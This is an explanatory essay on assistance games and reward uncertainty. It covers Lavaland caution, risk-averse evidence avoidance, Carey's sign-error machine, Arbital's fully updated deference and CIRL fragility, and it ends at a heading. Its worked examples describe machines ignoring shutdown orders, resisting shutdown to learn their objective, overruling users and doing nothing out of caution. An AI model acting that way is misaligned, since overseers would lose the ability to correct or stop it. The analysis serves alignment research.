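The experiment alone can't settle the sceptic's argument, because it compared a literal robot that was neither uncertain nor cautious with robots that were both. The appendix covers one of the missing cases, uncertainty without caution. A robot that planned for the average reward would ignore "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", because it would act as if it were certain of the mean objective.

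### What the posterior and the worst-case rule each contribute

Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes eight steps on dirt. The robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route is then worth 6, 16 or 26, and the detour is worth 12.

| Belief about the lava | Robot maximizes the average | Robot plans for the worst candidate |
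|---|---|---|
| −10, 0 or +10 | Crosses the lava | Takes the detour |
| Certainly 0 | Crosses the lava | Crosses the lava |

Removing the caution removes the safe behaviour here, which is consistent with the sceptic's third premise. But the second premise fails, because a worst-case rule has no effect on a robot with only one candidate reward.

The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Suppose it is certain that lava is harmless, but thinks each square of dirt could be worth anything from −1 to +1. The detour's worst case is now 12 − 8 = 4, and the short route's is 16 − 3 = 13, so planning for the worst case sends the robot into the lava. The worst-case rule makes the robot cautious, but only about what its posterior leaves uncertain.

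A fixed-objective robot would also avoid lava if it had a penalty for any terrain missing from its training. But suppose the training map included a pond a few steps off the robot's route. The penalty wouldn't apply to ponds, because they would be familiar terrain, and the robot would drive through one that lay on its short route.

The uncertain robot can reason that an engineer who valued ponds at +10 would probably have written a reward that sent it through them. The remaining values, 0 and −10, are about equally likely, so they average −5. The short route through the pond is then worth 11 and the detour 12, so the robot takes the detour even if it only maximizes the average. In this case, the robot behaves safely because it has a better belief, without any added caution.

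### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of the worst-case rule. The first judges a whole route by the single candidate that scores it lowest, while the second judges each step by whichever candidate scores that step lowest. The second version was substantially more robust. They suggest this is because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates, and the second version needed just one that penalized lava rather than one that was right about every terrain. Extra caution can therefore partly make up for a rough posterior.

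The choice of zero point also affects a robot that plans for the worst case, but not one that maximizes the average. Suppose route A is better than route B by 9 under one candidate objective and worse by 1 under another. If the designers set B's value to zero under both candidates, A is worth +9 or −1, so the worst-case robot picks B to avoid the −1. If they set A's value to zero instead, B is worth −9 or +1, and the robot picks A. It always picks the route set to zero unless the other is better under every candidate.

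When the starting state was the reference, the robot tended to stay where it was if it was very unsure. When the reference was its average behaviour in training, it tended to do something familiar. A third option was to compare each route with all the others available. The training reference worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

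The wrong reference can be dangerous. Suppose a robot starts in lava, and its starting state is the reference, which counts as zero. Moving to dirt would be a gain of 10 if lava is worth −10, but a loss of 10 if lava is worth +10. To avoid that possible loss, the robot stays in the lava. Designers supply their own idea of what is safe when they choose the reference, as they do when they choose the baseline for a side-effect penalty.

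Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that their robot avoids good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar square in the example were gold instead of lava, the robot would have the same beliefs about it and take the same detour. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this.

### Changing the caution and keeping the beliefs

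In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) hold an agent's beliefs constant and vary its caution, which comes closer to the comparison that Lavaland lacks. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in a game where an agent sees a handwritten digit. The agent gets 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and always 0.25 for asking for help.

The networks make similar predictions about digits but often different ones about unfamiliar pictures, and these differences represent the agent's uncertainty. To plan, the agent repeatedly samples N networks and improves its policy for the k that predict the lowest reward. It plans for nearly the worst case if k is 1 and N is 20, and for the average if k equals N.

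The agents then saw pictures of clothing and letters. Given one picture at a time, the most cautious agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing and 68 per cent of the letters. Agents that each relied on a single network asked for help with about 2 per cent of the clothing and 1 per cent of the letters. Agents with less cautious settings generally asked less often. On familiar digits, the most cautious agent was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for the agent that planned for the average. The cautious agent scored lower mainly because it asked for help it didn't need.

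An agent that maximizes the average can still have a reason to ask for help in this game. If all ten digits seem equally likely, naming one is worth only 0.1 on average. A second game removes that reason. It has no help option, and naming digit a is worth a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong, so an agent with no idea which digit is right expects −0.1 from every answer. It could lose 0.22 by answering 0 and 1.22 by answering 9, but only a cautious agent has a reason to prefer the smaller possible loss. The more cautious agents did choose lower digits when they saw clothing.

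Caution stopped helping when the agent's beliefs were poor. In a version of the first game with noisy rewards, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits. More cautious settings didn't make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that help was reliably worth 0.25. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) warn that whether a worst-case planner behaves cautiously depends critically on its beliefs.

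They found a similar pattern in a driving game. Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training and then on the road in the test. Agents that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the agents' networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it, and a cautious agent gives those predictions more weight.

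None of these agents could learn during the test, so their uncertainty could affect their behaviour only by making them cautious. Even an agent that asked for help just collected 0.25 and never found out the right answer. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) applies the same method to new situations where an agent may never be able to estimate the reward accurately. Caution seems most useful in those situations.

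Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, studies a robot that does learn, by asking a simulated person which of several reward functions works best in different environments. Liampas compared a cautious planner with one that maximized the average, using the same posterior for both. While the posterior was still vague, the cautious robot's results were less variable, but it earned much less reward. The two reached their best performance at about the same time, once the answers had made the person's wishes clear. Caution reduced the risk in the meantime, and learning removed the need for it. (The questions followed a fixed schedule, so this experiment doesn't show what makes an agent choose to ask.)

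Too much caution can do harm. One of Liampas's planners subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward, and Liampas warns that a large enough multiple could make a robot prefer an action it is certain will do harm. Suppose one action is certainly worth −5, and another is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. The second has an average of 8 and a variance of 16, so with a multiple of 1 it scores −8, while the first scores −5. The robot picks the first, although every candidate objective ranks the second higher.

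### Why a cautious agent may not want to know

In the meadow example, a machine that maximized the average waited a season, losing 2, to learn whether clearing was worth +12 or −10. A machine that plans for the worst case leaves the meadow alone without waiting, because the worst result is −2 if it waits and 0 if it leaves the meadow alone. Its caution protects the meadow, but people who want the crops never get them.

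*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) sets out the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows a less extreme kind of caution. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the agent gives possible improvements less weight, so the worst outcome matters more. Waiting, which has a worst outcome of −2 and a 0.5 probability of an outcome 12 higher, is then worth −2 + 0.5² × 12 = 1.

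| Decision rule | Clear now | Leave alone | Wait | Waits if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | −4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst case | −10 | 0 | −2 | Never waits at any cost |

More caution makes the machine less willing to give something up for evidence, because it has a safe alternative that requires none. When the alternative is risky, caution can have the opposite effect. The hotel assistant that expected a booking to be worth between −10 and 90 bypassed Alice if more than 1.2 per cent of her answers were wrong. A more cautious assistant, with r(p) = p², would tolerate an error rate of about 2 per cent.

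A cautious agent may even refuse free information. Campbell-Moore and Salow's example uses lottery tickets, but the same numbers work for an assistant that is unsure what Alice wants. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possibilities. Plan A is worth 1,000 in all of them. Plan B is worth 1,000 in 89 of them, 2,000 in 10, and nothing in the last one.

With r(p) = p², plan B is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the assistant prefers plan A. Suppose it could ask, without penalty, whether Alice's wishes are among the 89. If they are, the plans are equally good. If they aren't, plan B is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the assistant would switch to it. Asking therefore leads to the same outcomes as choosing plan B, so the assistant doesn't ask, because it currently considers plan B worse. An assistant that maximized the average would choose plan B anyway and would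 lose nothing by hearing the answer.

Buchak's explanation is that useful evidence can also be misleading. Here, the answer might persuade the assistant to switch to plan B when plan B is worthless. For an agent that maximizes the average, the possible benefits always make up for this risk, but a cautious agent gives the risk more weight.

This is the basis of Neth's first argument against relying on the off-switch game. Designers might reasonably want a machine to be sensitive to risk, as many people are, but they would then lose the guarantee that it will choose to learn what people prefer. One reply is that designers shouldn't build risk-sensitive machines. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers this restriction a significant drawback.

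Designers could instead build an assistant that commits to a plan in advance. It could then ask the question and still choose plan A, but it would have no use for the answer. Giving it a separate goal of accurate beliefs may not help either. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that an agent that pursues accuracy in the same cautious way can also have reason to avoid evidence.

Agents that are averse to ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities, have a similar problem. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, gives the example of a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall, but not how either relates to where people live. If one patient in three has tuberculosis, always diagnosing flu is wrong a third of the time. Once the doctor takes the address into account, the probability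 of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, so the strategy with the best worst case is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The doctor does better by ignoring the address. An assistant that knew just as little about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes could have the same reason to ignore their behaviour.

Some forms of caution leave an agent more reason to learn. Regret is the difference between what an agent gets and the best it could have got. In the meadow example, a machine that minimizes its largest possible regret would wait, because its regret would be only 2, compared with up to 10 for clearing the meadow and 12 for leaving it alone. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, finds that there is always some possible experiment that such an agent would value, whereas a worst-case agent sometimes has no use for any experiment. But if the Lavaland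 robot used this rule and couldn't ask anyone, it would cross the lava, because its regret could reach 14 for the detour, if the lava turned out to be good, and only 6 for the short route.

### Four kinds of agent

| Agent | Asks what people want | Accepts correction | Avoids what it can't undo | Learns from behaviour what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, not cautious | No | No, or indifferent | No | No |
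| Certain, cautious | Only for permission, if it has a rule | In some designs | Yes | No |
| Uncertain, not cautious | Yes, if the answer is worth the cost | Yes, if the person is reliable enough | Yes, if evidence is coming and waiting is cheap | Yes |
| Uncertain, cautious | Sometimes, but may refuse free information | Often more readily | Yes, even without evidence, if its doubts are in the right place | Yes, if it accepts the evidence |

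The certain agent with no added caution is the ordinary fixed-objective agent, which usually has no reason to show any of the four behaviours.

AUP and Nayebi's ranking partly support the sceptic's second premise, because they reproduce some of the safe behaviour by making this agent cautious. But neither lets the agent learn what people want.

The strongest evidence against the sceptic's third premise is that uncertain agents asked or waited without any added caution. The restaurant assistant, the first hotel assistant and the uncertain machine in the meadow all did so while only maximizing the average. The premise is right about Lavaland because the robot had nobody to ask and expected no other evidence about lava.

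An agent that is both uncertain and cautious can protect people before it has learned what they want. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes such an agent, which has beliefs about how much other agents value each state of the world. It loses reward for leaving them worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Unlike AUP, this design protects what the agent believes others value. But an agent that is both cautious and uncertain may do nothing and never find out what people want.

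If the Lavaland robot could ask about the lava for a penalty of 1, it would ask if it maximized its average reward. It could then take the better route in each case, avoiding harmful lava and still collecting a pot of gold, for an average of 18 − 1 = 17 instead of 16. A robot that maximized its worst-case reward would take the detour without asking, because the detour is worth 12 and the worst result of asking is 11.

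Caution therefore explains why the robot stays out of the lava when it can't get an answer, though it must still believe that lava might be harmful. Its uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to ask and lets it use the answer. A designer could combine the two by having the robot plan for the worst case only when it can't get an answer, and decide whether to ask based on the average gain over what it would otherwise do. Without an answer, this robot would take the detour, worth 12, so it would give up as much as 6 to ask. The robot that always maximized the average would give up no more than 2.

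## The objection that the specification problem is only renamed

Before the Lavaland robot can ask about lava or plan a detour, its designers have to give it candidate rewards, a prior over them and a model of the person who might answer. Russell proposed uncertain objectives because people can't reliably write a correct reward function. A critic can object that designers now have several other things to write correctly:

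1. The designers of a reward-uncertain agent must specify its prior, its hypothesis space, its human model and whose wishes count.
2. These are as hard to get right as a reward function.
3. An error in any of them does as much harm as an error in a reward function.
4. So making the agent uncertain renames the specification problem without making it easier.

### What designers still have to supply

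Researchers who work on assistance games largely accept the first premise. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the prior over the person's goals. It also notes that what the machine learns from an action depends on its whole model of how the person behaves. The same action could be routine work or a deliberate lesson, and a machine that confuses the two will read too much or too little into it. *AssistanceZero* lists the need for a human model and the difficulty of planning under uncertainty as the two main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings.

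Designers also have to decide whose wishes the machine should learn. Eckersley worries in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that assistance games pool the preferences of people who exist now, which could amount to a dictatorship of the present. People not yet born have no behaviour for a machine to observe.

The second premise has at least two defenders. Neth says the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. The prior hardly mattered in the original off-switch game, but it matters once people's signals can mislead the machine.

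Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly doubts that describing people's mistakes is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks nobody knows how to work out a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, full knowledge of what that person would do in every situation. Better prediction doesn't help, because perfect predictions of people only allow a machine to copy them, mistakes included. To do better than people, it has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Simple models of error have been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving, but Christiano doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

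The third premise matters because, as Hong and colleagues write, the whole framework of reward learning "seems ill-fated" if small errors in the human model can cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

### A sign error in one machine in ten

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm a single programming error can cause in a machine that is uncertain about its reward. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one. Depending on the person's preferences, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and tells the machine what to do. The machine doesn't know, but it assumes that people nearly always recommend the better action, so it treats their orders as strong evidence of the risky action's value.

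In 90 per cent of machines, the reward function is correct. In the other 10 per cent, it has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person's order reveals about θ.

In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Each is worth −50, so together they contribute −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. If the person always recommends the better action, working machines average 1.5 and faulty ones −24, for an overall average of −1.05.

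Carey then lets the person order the machine to shut down, which is worth 0, after it has started the risky action but before it has done any harm. The faulty machine ignores the order because it expects at least 2 from continuing. It is uncertain about its objective, but only about how good the risky action is. As in the off-switch game, a machine gains from deferring only if it thinks the action could be bad.

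A hard-coded stop works better. It shuts the machine down on request, whatever the machine believes. The person can now recommend the safe action every time and stop any machine that starts the risky one. Working machines obey and are worth 1, while the stop limits faulty ones to 0, so the average is 0.9. (A person who recommended the better action and used the stop only when θ was 1 would do better still, with an average of 1.45.)

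The stop protects people only if the machine can't avoid it. Carey adds a second route to the risky action, and the stop has no effect on that route. The faulty machine takes it because it accounts for the fact that people sometimes order a shutdown by mistake. This brings back the contribution of −2.5.

Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, working machines shut down as well, and the person gets nothing from any of them. A subtler scheme gives the machine exactly as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. A faulty machine then accepts shutdown if avoiding it has even a slight disadvantage. But the machine avoids shutdown if doing so brings a slight benefit, perhaps because it can use the button's parts or computing power for something else.

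### The same error in a fixed-objective machine

A fair comparison needs the same sign error in a fixed-objective machine, one that is certain of the mean objective. Without the error, this machine values the risky action at 2 − 26 = −24, so it takes the safe action, worth 1. With the error, it values the risky action at 2 + 26 = 28 and takes it, although the action's true average value is −24.

The faulty fixed machine therefore does no worse than the faulty uncertain one. The uncertain design is still better overall, at −1.05 compared with −1.5 for the fixed design, but only because its working machines average 1.5 instead of 1. Its uncertainty about θ gives no protection against the sign error.

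The hard-coded stop also works equally well on both designs, which both average 0.9 if the person always recommends the safe action and stops any machine that does something else. Carey concludes that designers should build a small, simple shutdown module with code they can verify, which would work even if they had made serious mistakes elsewhere. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so Carey is criticizing the reliance on uncertainty alone to make a machine accept shutdown.

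### What evidence can correct

The third premise is right about the sign error, but many design errors are less extreme. With the sign error, the faulty machine assigns no probability to −50, the true value of the risky action when θ is 1. Unlike a fixed objective, which has to be the right one, a prior only has to give the right objective enough probability for the machine to identify it from evidence.

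Suppose that the reward function is correct, but the designers think only 1 per cent of people have θ = 1, when in fact half do. The machine expects one order in 200 to be wrong. Someone with θ = 1 tells it to take the safe action. That order has a probability of 99.5 per cent if θ is 1 and 0.5 per cent if θ is 0, so the odds that θ is 1 become:

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.995 / 0.005) = 2.01

The probability that θ is 1 rises from 1 per cent to 67 per cent. The risky action now has an expected value of about −33, so the machine obeys. If the designers had given θ = 1 a probability of zero, the odds would have been 0 × 199 = 0, and further orders could not have raised them. The table shows the effect of repeating the order, assuming any mistakes are independent.

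| Prior probability that θ = 1 | After one order | After two orders | After three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.02% | 4% | 89% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The machine takes the safe action once it assigns a probability of more than about 2 per cent to θ being 1. A single order is therefore enough if the machine's prior probability that θ is 1 is above roughly one in 10,000. A machine with a prior of one in a million would need two orders, and the expected benefit of the second would be so small that the machine would hardly wait for it. Evidence can correct a poor prior only if it arrives before the machine does something harmful.

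The prior also has to be less extreme when people are less reliable. If the machine expected one order in ten to be wrong, it would obey a single order only if its prior was above about one in 460. This supports part of Neth's worry. The hotel assistant that overruled Alice had always given some probability to her not wanting the booking, but too little. But designers have far more room for error with a prior than with a fixed objective, so "equally hard" seems too strong.

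Designers can protect against sign errors in the same way. Suppose they allow a 2 per cent chance that the sign in the reward function is wrong, and then make Carey's mistake. The faulty machine still assigns −50 a probability of 1 per cent, and one order to take the safe action raises this to 67 per cent. So the machine obeys, and the average over all machines rises from −1.05 to 1.5. A matched fixed machine has the same doubt averaged into its objective, but a faulty one still takes the risky action.

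This only works if the designers have thought of sign errors. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar problems, and argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would need shortcuts, and each shortcut might contain a bug. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* responds to a similar concern by arguing that approximate Bayesian methods are still better than ignoring uncertainty. That is true if the approximation leaves some probability on the truth, but a machine whose shortcut has ruled out the truth is no better off than Carey's faulty one.

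Designers who aren't sure what to include in the hypothesis space should usually include too much, as Milli and colleagues recommend for features. However, a wider hypothesis space can make small errors in the human model more harmful.

Some errors would also get past the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys at first and tests whether it can make sense of its orders. Carey imagines a machine that treats two different actions as the same one. The person keeps choosing the better action, and the machine judges each of its predictions correct because it can't tell the two actions apart. It passes the check and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the machine would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

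Neth presents the general difficulty as a dilemma. Researchers can prove that a machine will defer if they make strong assumptions about it, but real machines may not satisfy them. With weaker assumptions, researchers can cover more machines but prove much less. He still considers his arguments compatible with the broad idea of machines learning what people want as they go.

### When people have no single objective

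A prior can include a person's true objective only if the person has one. Christiano thinks we may eventually learn from cognitive science that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined". Spizzirri (2026) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that the utility function that the AI in an assistance game tries to learn may not exist.

The argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can completely represent what people value. In an assistance game, the machine assigns probabilities to different utility functions. Spizzirri points out that this excludes the possibility that the person has no utility function. In Bayesian terms, that possibility has a prior of zero.

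Spizzirri combines this with two other problems. We can't infer what people ought to choose from what they do choose, and assuming that people have a utility function only "relocates" this gap. AI systems also change the world in ways that alter what values mean. For example, designers might train an assistant to get consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Users then become so close to the assistant that they approve things they would never have accepted from a stranger. If every candidate objective treats approval as consent, the assistant can't learn the difference from anything users say.

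Spizzirri's "trap" is the combination of these problems, and it takes effect when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. Spizzirri considers Russell's approach a real improvement on standard methods for inferring rewards, because the machine defers to human correction. But evidence changes only the probabilities of the candidate utility functions, not the assumption that people have a utility function or the concepts used to describe the candidates.

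The proposed alternative is much less developed. Spizzirri wants systems whose values and concepts form through continuing interaction with people, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is achievable. Such a system's values might drift away from human values, someone might manipulate it, and the rules for monitoring it could become another fixed specification.

The argument also gives no reason to prefer a fixed objective. A fixed-objective agent assumes not only that people have a utility function but also that its designers know which one. (Spizzirri does think that fixed specifications are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor.)

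*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows how to model a person who has several utility functions. Suppose someone judges holidays by how restful and how adventurous they are. The beach scores 8 for rest and 3 for adventure, while the mountains score 4 and 6. Neither is better on both counts, and the person has no settled view of how to trade rest against adventure. Their preferences are incomplete because they don't rank the two options.

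If a questionnaire forces this person to choose, they may improvise weights for rest and adventure. With equal weights, the beach wins by 5.5 to 5. If a week later they give rest a weight of only 0.35, the mountains win by 5.3 to 4.75. A machine that assumes a single utility function will treat such reversals as mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer. The paper proves that the person will seem more error-prone when the trade-offs are larger.

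The paper's solution is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to have the machine learn several utility functions. In one simulated example, a machine learned two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could keep more than one option. The learned functions ranked the options the same way as the real ones. With several utility functions, the paper's results about deference are essentially the same as those from Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, so uncertainty still matters when people make mistakes.

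This removes one of the assumptions that Spizzirri criticizes, but the machine still has to decide what to do about options it can't compare. Spizzirri argues that any such system must eventually weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. The machine in the paper does nothing when it is undecided, which is reasonable for booking a holiday but could be disastrous for a doctor's assistant in an emergency.

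### Impossibility theorems as a case for uncertainty

Eckersley argues that conflicts between values are a reason to make objectives uncertain. The argument uses theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find plausible. It starts with a population in which everyone is equally and extremely happy:

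1. Make these people slightly happier, and add many others whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse.
2. Replace everyone with an equal population of the same size, in which each life is only a little better than the lives just added. If enough people were added, the more equal population is at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is better.
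4. The original population was at least as good as any population of lives that are barely worth living, however large.

The first three principles imply that the last population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. A utility function puts all the populations in a single order, so it must break at least one principle. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this, because their answers to a series of comparisons will reflect the same conflict.

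Eckersley proposes two ways to make the objective uncertain. The first is an ordering that leaves at least two of the four comparisons undecided, because any three would settle the fourth. The second is a probability distribution over complete orderings. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1, and the largest is therefore at least 1/4. In general, for a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, the largest probability is at least 1/(n + 1).

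This uncertainty differs from Russell's because a machine could know everything about people's preferences and still face the conflict. It also requires a different decision rule. An agent that averages over candidate utility functions acts on the mean objective, which is a single ordering and so breaks at least one principle. Eckersley suggests that a system should instead take the action most likely to be best only if its probability of being best exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the system considers four orderings equally likely, and each breaks a different principle. Each population is best in exactly one ordering, so all are equally likely to be best and the system asks for supervision.

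Eckersley ends by conjecturing that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the two conflict for an expected-reward maximizer that can learn nothing more. Its objective is uncertain, but it behaves as if it were certain of the mean objective. If that objective is open-ended, the first conjecture predicts that an agent certain of it will almost always try to disempower people, so the uncertain agent would too, contrary to the second conjecture.

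### Which errors are only renamed

Carey's game, without any shutdown option, makes it possible to compare design errors one at a time. The table gives the average result for a machine with each error when half of all people have θ = 1. Unless otherwise noted, people always recommend the better action, and an uncertain machine expects one wrong order in 200.

| Design error | Uncertain machine | Matched fixed machine |
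|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 |
| Prior gives θ = 1 a probability of 1% | 1.5 | −24 |
| Prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero | −24 | −24 |
| Sign error, with a 2% doubt about the sign | 1.5 | −24 |
| Sign error, with no doubt about the sign | −24 | −24 |
| Machine expects one wrong order in 200, but one in ten is wrong | −1.1 | 1 |
| Machine believes that people nearly always recommend the worse action | −24.5 | 1 |

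Uncertainty about the objective greatly reduces the harm from a poor prior, as long as the prior gives the true objective some probability and people's orders are reliable. If the prior rules out the true objective, the designers have only renamed the specification problem, and the uncertain machine fails just as one with a fixed objective does.

Errors in the human model can be worse than renamed. The fixed machine doesn't use a human model, so it keeps taking the safe action, while the uncertain machine follows evidence that it misunderstands. It falls behind the fixed machine once more than about 2 per cent of orders are wrong. (The fixed machine benefits here from having an option that suits everyone fairly well, as it did in the office task.)

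More evidence can help if people are less reliable than the machine thinks but still usually right. If the person in the second-to-last row gave the order five times, and their mistakes were independent, the uncertain machine would average about 1.3 and do better than the fixed one. More orders would not help the machine in the last row, because each one would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

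Hong and colleagues' more hopeful theorem covers errors between these extremes, but it bounds only the error in the inferred reward. They point out that in some environments a small error in that reward produces a large difference in results. A designer who doesn't know where the machine will operate therefore can't use the theorem to bound the harm.

Uncertainty about what people want also can't correct a mistake about whose wishes count. Suppose the designers of the meadow machine include only the people who live nearby today. The machine may wait a season and learn exactly what those people want, but it will learn nothing about what their grandchildren would have wanted. To find that out, it would also need to be uncertain about whom to include, and its designers would have to decide what could count as evidence for including someone.

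## What happens when the agent has nothing left to learn

In Carey's game, the uncertain machine did better than the fixed one because it learned from people's orders. Each order, answer or refusal leaves such a machine with less to learn, and so with less reason to defer.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that having nothing left to learn defeats the purpose of making an agent uncertain about its objective. An agent has fully updated once it has taken in all the evidence about people's wishes that it can reasonably get. It then has no further reason to let people overrule it, and if it can foresee reaching that point, it may start resisting much earlier.

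### Six options and a shutdown button

In Arbital's example, a machine gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the correct one. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The machine also believes that people's behaviour tracks the correct function, so whatever they pursue will score fairly well under it. When it begins to favour U₁ and act on it, its programmers head for the shutdown button. The machine concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each.

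Arbital leaves the payoffs as symbols, so the following numbers are invented. If the machine pursues the correct function by itself, the result is worth 100. Pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 50 if either one is correct. If people switch the machine off and carry on without it, the result is worth 60.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 |
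| Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave things to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is correct, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of resisting and learning |

Without the last option, the machine should shut down, even though people achieve much less than it could if it knew the correct function. Arbital's condition for this is

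½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where m is the outcome of pursuing the average, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. Here the left side is 50 and the right side is 60. The condition fails if a compromise is good enough. If U₂ counted paperclips and U₃ counted staples, a universe filled half with each would beat anything people would plausibly do. It gets easier to satisfy when the machine has many incompatible candidates. With 1,000 of them, a compromise might be worth only 0.1, and people would merely have to do better than that.

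The last option removes this advantage. The machine prefers it to shutdown whenever resisting and learning together reduce its payoff by less than 40. Adding more candidates doesn't help much, because a machine that can learn the correct function still gets about 100. The choice now depends on whether the machine expects to serve that function better than people would, and a more capable machine is more likely to expect this.

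The original off-switch game ended after one action, so the robot could not carry out such a plan. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a longer game. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that accepts correction, including shutdown.) Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible tasks. It proposes a task worth −1 to its owner, who presses the off switch. If the robot thinks the other task is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0, so the robot sits out the round and stays on.

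This is fairly mild disobedience, since the robot does drop the task its owner refused. Giving the owner a way to say "wait" also fixes it. A rational owner would then press the switch only if the other task was no good either, so the robot would gain nothing by staying on. But this works only if the robot believes its owner knows what the robot might do later.

### When the machine is right about people, and when it is wrong

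If the machine has learned what people really want, its resistance may be harmless. It will resist being switched off only when shutdown would leave them worse off by their own standards. If they care about staying in charge, it will have learned that too, and will treat their loss of control as a reason not to resist. One participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks it would be fine. The system wouldn't need perfect knowledge either, because a household robot can be useful without ever finding the best cleaning schedule.

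If the machine has settled on the wrong objective, the same resistance is dangerous. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a machine that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the machine decides that they are too embarrassed to admit to liking such a plain flavor.

A machine could become overconfident without starting from a strange prior. Suppose it gives vanilla and chocolate even odds of being a person's favourite, and expects one choice in 20 to be a mistake. The person buys vanilla five times, but the machine doesn't know that the local shop has no chocolate. Each purchase multiplies the machine's odds by 19, so after five purchases they are about 2.5 million to one in favour of vanilla.

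Now the person asks for chocolate. If the machine treats each request as a separate choice with the same error rate, five requests cancel out the five purchases, and a sixth makes it 95 per cent sure that the person prefers chocolate. If it also believes that one vanilla lover in 100 always claims to prefer chocolate, the probability it assigns to chocolate never rises above about 1 in 29,000, however often the person asks. This is because a vanilla lover who always pretends is as likely to make the tenth request as the first.

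The machine's only mistake was about what the shop sold. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues more generally that a mistaken model of humans or a bad prior over their values is a bigger problem for a fully updated machine than human irrationality. The machine can cope with irrationality if it knows how people go wrong, but either of those errors can mislead it permanently.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

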